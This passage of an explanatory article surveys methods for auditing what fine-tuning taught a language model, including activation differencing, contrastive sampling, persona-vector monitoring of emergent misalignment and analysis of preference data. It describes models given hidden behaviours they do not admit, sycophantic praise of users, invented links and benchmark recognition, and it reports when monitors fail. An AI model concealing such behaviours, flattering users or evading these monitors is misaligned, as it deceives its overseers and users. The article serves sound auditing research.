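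Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares the fine-tuned model with the original in four steps:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result at each of the five positions.
3. Turn each average difference into words. A technique called Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, then records which words the model considers most likely.
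4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary chat prompts, and read the answers.

Averaging matters because most differences between the two models vary from text to text. If these differences are unrelated across texts, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks them to about a hundredth of their size, while a shift that appears on every text stays the same size.

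One test model had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Patchscope's top words for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues added the difference back and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began with "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

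The researchers tested how informative these clues are by giving them to an investigating agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out the training goals of 33 fine-tuned models, most of which had learned false facts or harmful advice. A baseline agent received ordinary answers instead of the clues but could send the models up to 50 prompts. Another language model graded both agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

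| Agent | Prompts allowed | Identified the broad goal (grade 2 or more) | Identified specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences identified the broad goal more than twice as often as the baseline, and the paper reports that it did over 30 times better on specific details. The second ratio is imprecise because the baseline's 1% is probably only one or two runs. One per cent of 33 models is less than one model, so the percentages presumably count all five runs per model, or 165 runs in total. The standard for the broad goal was also low. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to identify the topic.

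### Does narrow training make this too easy?

Every example in these fine-tuning datasets was about much the same thing. *narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) argues that such training makes a subject unusually prominent in the model's activations, even where it is irrelevant. Slocum had wanted to test auditing methods on models with implanted false facts, but the facts were so prominent that the test was too easy.

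Minder and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. They reset the fine-tuned model's activations to their original values only along the direction of the average difference. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose, so the constant shift had helped the model predict those data. Loss on ordinary text fell for the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had worsened their predictions of that text. The result for Gemma was unclear. The researchers interpret the shift as a form of overfitting.

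They then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the 40,000 fine-tuning samples. Adding just 4,000 samples of it weakened the signal substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The signal may have weakened partly because some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

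Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing unrelated data into training is a less reliable way to hide a habit. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Across eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to detect in two, made it easier to detect in two, and made little difference in four.

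Those eight comparisons used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing tended to make detection somewhat harder with the logit lens, which converts activations directly into words. Minder and colleagues' method also included the logit lens, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Distillation had a larger effect. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% in students trained on those models' answers, although the students showed the quirk about as often. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces of the unnatural documents it uses, whereas a student learns the quirk from answers in its teacher's ordinary style. This is a practical problem because developers often train models on other models' answers.

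Some real training is narrow, though. Cloud and Slocum point out that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data, so the easy cases also occur outside laboratories.

### Exact facts from output probabilities

Comparing the two models' output probabilities can reveal more detail than comparing their activations, at least for implanted facts. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, have the fine-tuned model continue vague openings such as "The" or "In", without the usual chat format. They choose each next token using

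$$\log p_{\text{new}}=(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\beta\log p_{\text{original}}+\text{constant}$$

Suppose both models give "the" a probability of 0.30, while fine-tuning has raised the probability of "cake" from 0.005 to 0.05. With β at 1, each word's score is its new probability squared, then divided by its old probability. This gives 0.30 for "the" and 0.50 for "cake". The fine-tuned model alone would be six times more likely to write "the" than "cake", but with these scores "cake" is more likely. A cut-off removes words that have a very low probability under the fine-tuned model.

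This method recovered exact names, numbers and procedures from the models with false facts in Minder and colleagues' study. It averaged at least 4 out of 5 in 16 of 20 cases, on a scale that gave little credit for identifying only the topic. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on the same scale. Setting β to zero, which removes the comparison, still gave an average of 3.71 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, so sampling without the chat format was enough to recover much of the information. The same setting averaged only 1.82 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

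A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez also kept appearing in the outputs, though nobody had meant to teach the models about her. She was a baking researcher in one model's outputs and a materials chemist in another's. Claude Sonnet had written the synthetic training documents and had reused the character across unrelated subjects. For four of the five sets of facts, she appeared in 24.6% to 56.0% of the documents.

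### Tracking a named trait

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, start with a chosen trait, such as sycophancy, whereas activation differencing doesn't require a guess about what changed. Researchers write some prompts that make the model show the trait and others that suppress it, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups of prompts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract the vector from only a plain description of the trait.

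Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use a similar procedure to follow training. For harmlessness, five system prompts tell the model to be safe and responsible, and five tell it that it has no safety constraints. Combining each prompt with 30 questions gives 150 activations on each side. If their averages are $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$, the direction d and the model's later movement along it are

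$$d=\frac{\bar h^+-\bar h^-}{\lVert\bar h^+-\bar h^-\rVert}\qquad \Delta s=(\bar h_{\text{now}}-\bar h_{\text{start}})\cdot d$$

The last two averages come from running each checkpoint and the starting model on 115 neutral prompts. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two and d were (0.6, 0.8). If the average activation moves from (2, 1) to (3, 3), the model has moved 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 units towards the trait.

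This assumes that a direction found in the starting model keeps its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some support, since persona vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model.

Nghiem and colleagues compared how well several signals warned of emergent misalignment in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to general questions were misaligned. They fitted a predictor for each signal on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from training on three other datasets. Of those checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

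| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Training loss was better than chance but missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints. The seven directions were for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, so the choice of traits mattered. The kind of predictor mattered too. The result in the table comes from a random forest, which can combine the seven measurements in nonlinear ways. A linear predictor using the same measurements missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%, which made it about as good overall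 as the single "evil" vector.

The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model's answers crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It takes little compute, so it is useful for deciding when to run a full behavioural test, but it is much less useful for predicting dangerous behaviour.

A further experiment tested whether the monitor responds to any large change. The researchers trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous or harmless answers. Harmless training moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous training did. Across all four models, the monitor still missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

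It worked much less well under other conditions. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until Nghiem and colleagues refitted it on that model's own training runs, which lowered the miss rate to 16.4%. It missed about 22% when training updated all the weights instead of an adapter, and 68.0% when they left harmful advice and dangerous sports tips out of the data used to fit it. It also failed on models that started out misaligned, even after refitting.

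A persona vector can also affect behavior other than the trait it is named for. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, added a hallucination vector while models trained on data that encourage hallucination, then removed it. As with inoculation, the aim is that the model won't need to learn the trait itself. At full strength, the vector cut Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the model's hallucination score remained at 77.3%. Its MMLU scores barely changed.

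The vector affected refusals more than hallucination. The training data on its own had weakened refusals, so the vector may mainly have prevented that damage. Each figure also comes from a single run. Still, a developer who saw a model move along this direction couldn't safely conclude that the model would invent more facts.

### Reading a dataset before training on it

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, tries to predict before training begins what a model will learn from a dataset. The results below come from Goodfire itself, which is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers.

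Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, apply the method to preference data, where each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. They run the model on both answers and use a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features. They then group features that tend to occur together, and group the pairs of answers by topic, regardless of which answer people preferred.

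For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The prediction for a group of pairs is

$$\Delta=\text{average score in the group}-\text{average score elsewhere}$$

Suppose a group contains 1,000 pairs about illegal requests. In 500 of them, a feature for refusing is active only in the rejected answer, and in 100 it is active only in the chosen answer, so its average score is −0.4. If its average outside the group is 0.1, Δ is −0.5, and the method predicts that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the average outside the group corrects for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer and therefore activating more features.

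The main test used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on it and compared the features in the model's outputs before and after training. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in how much each group of features changed. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, probably lower because many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures measure how well the predictions matched changes in features on Dolci prompts, so they don't show how often the method would predict a fault that users notice.

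Some of the predicted changes did appear as visible faults. In some pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request presented as fiction, and training made the model less safe on standard tests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes other cases. After training, the model gave more links to resources on sensitive topics, but nearly all of them were invented. It also began to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although its scores on general tests of sycophancy barely changed. One cluster consisted of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The rejected answers were refusals to write the scene, so the model learned to write such stories enthusiastically, which few people would think to test for.

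The features in Goodfire's method show how the chosen and rejected answers differ, but the model may not learn every difference. The method therefore depends on an inference about what training will teach, as does asking a language model to read the data. Goodfire argues instead that its method measures this directly, while a language model could only guess.

Once developers have found an unwanted concept, they can subtract a multiple of its feature score s from the reward:

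$$r'=r-\lambda s$$

Reversing the sign to encourage refusals improved refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Narrower habits were harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce the physics flattery, the odd fan fiction, the invented links and the model's ability to recognise benchmark questions. The best fix for each reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering the fan fiction out of the preference data didn't fully work, and the team found a larger set of similar examples in data from an earlier training stage.

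The researchers also added mentions of goblins to 5% of the training data, which led the model to mention them in about half of its responses on one set of tests. Several fixes greatly reduced the habit. Goodfire says its method identified the goblins too, but the fixes relied on separate examples written to show the habit. The success of these fixes is therefore evidence that developers can remove a habit they already know about.

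### Access, baselines and named traits

Training software calculates loss anyway, while each of these methods needs something more.

| Method | Access needed | Baseline | Named trait needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differencing | Activations of both models | Original model | No |
| Comparing output probabilities | Token probabilities of both models | Original model | No |
| Persona vectors | Activations at each checkpoint | Starting model | Yes |
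| Goodfire's method | Starting model's activations and the preference data | Rejected answers | No |

Reading activations requires access to the model's weights. Developers have this access and can keep a copy of the starting model, but outside auditors often have neither. This limits auditors, because Szablewski and colleagues generally got their strongest results by comparing a model with a reference version. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure for finding a trait's direction from its name fails for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes be used instead.

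Auditors with access to a model's internals also still need good prompts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country, that the models don't admit to when asked. They gave an investigating agent various auditing tools, and the most effective ones used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being investigated.
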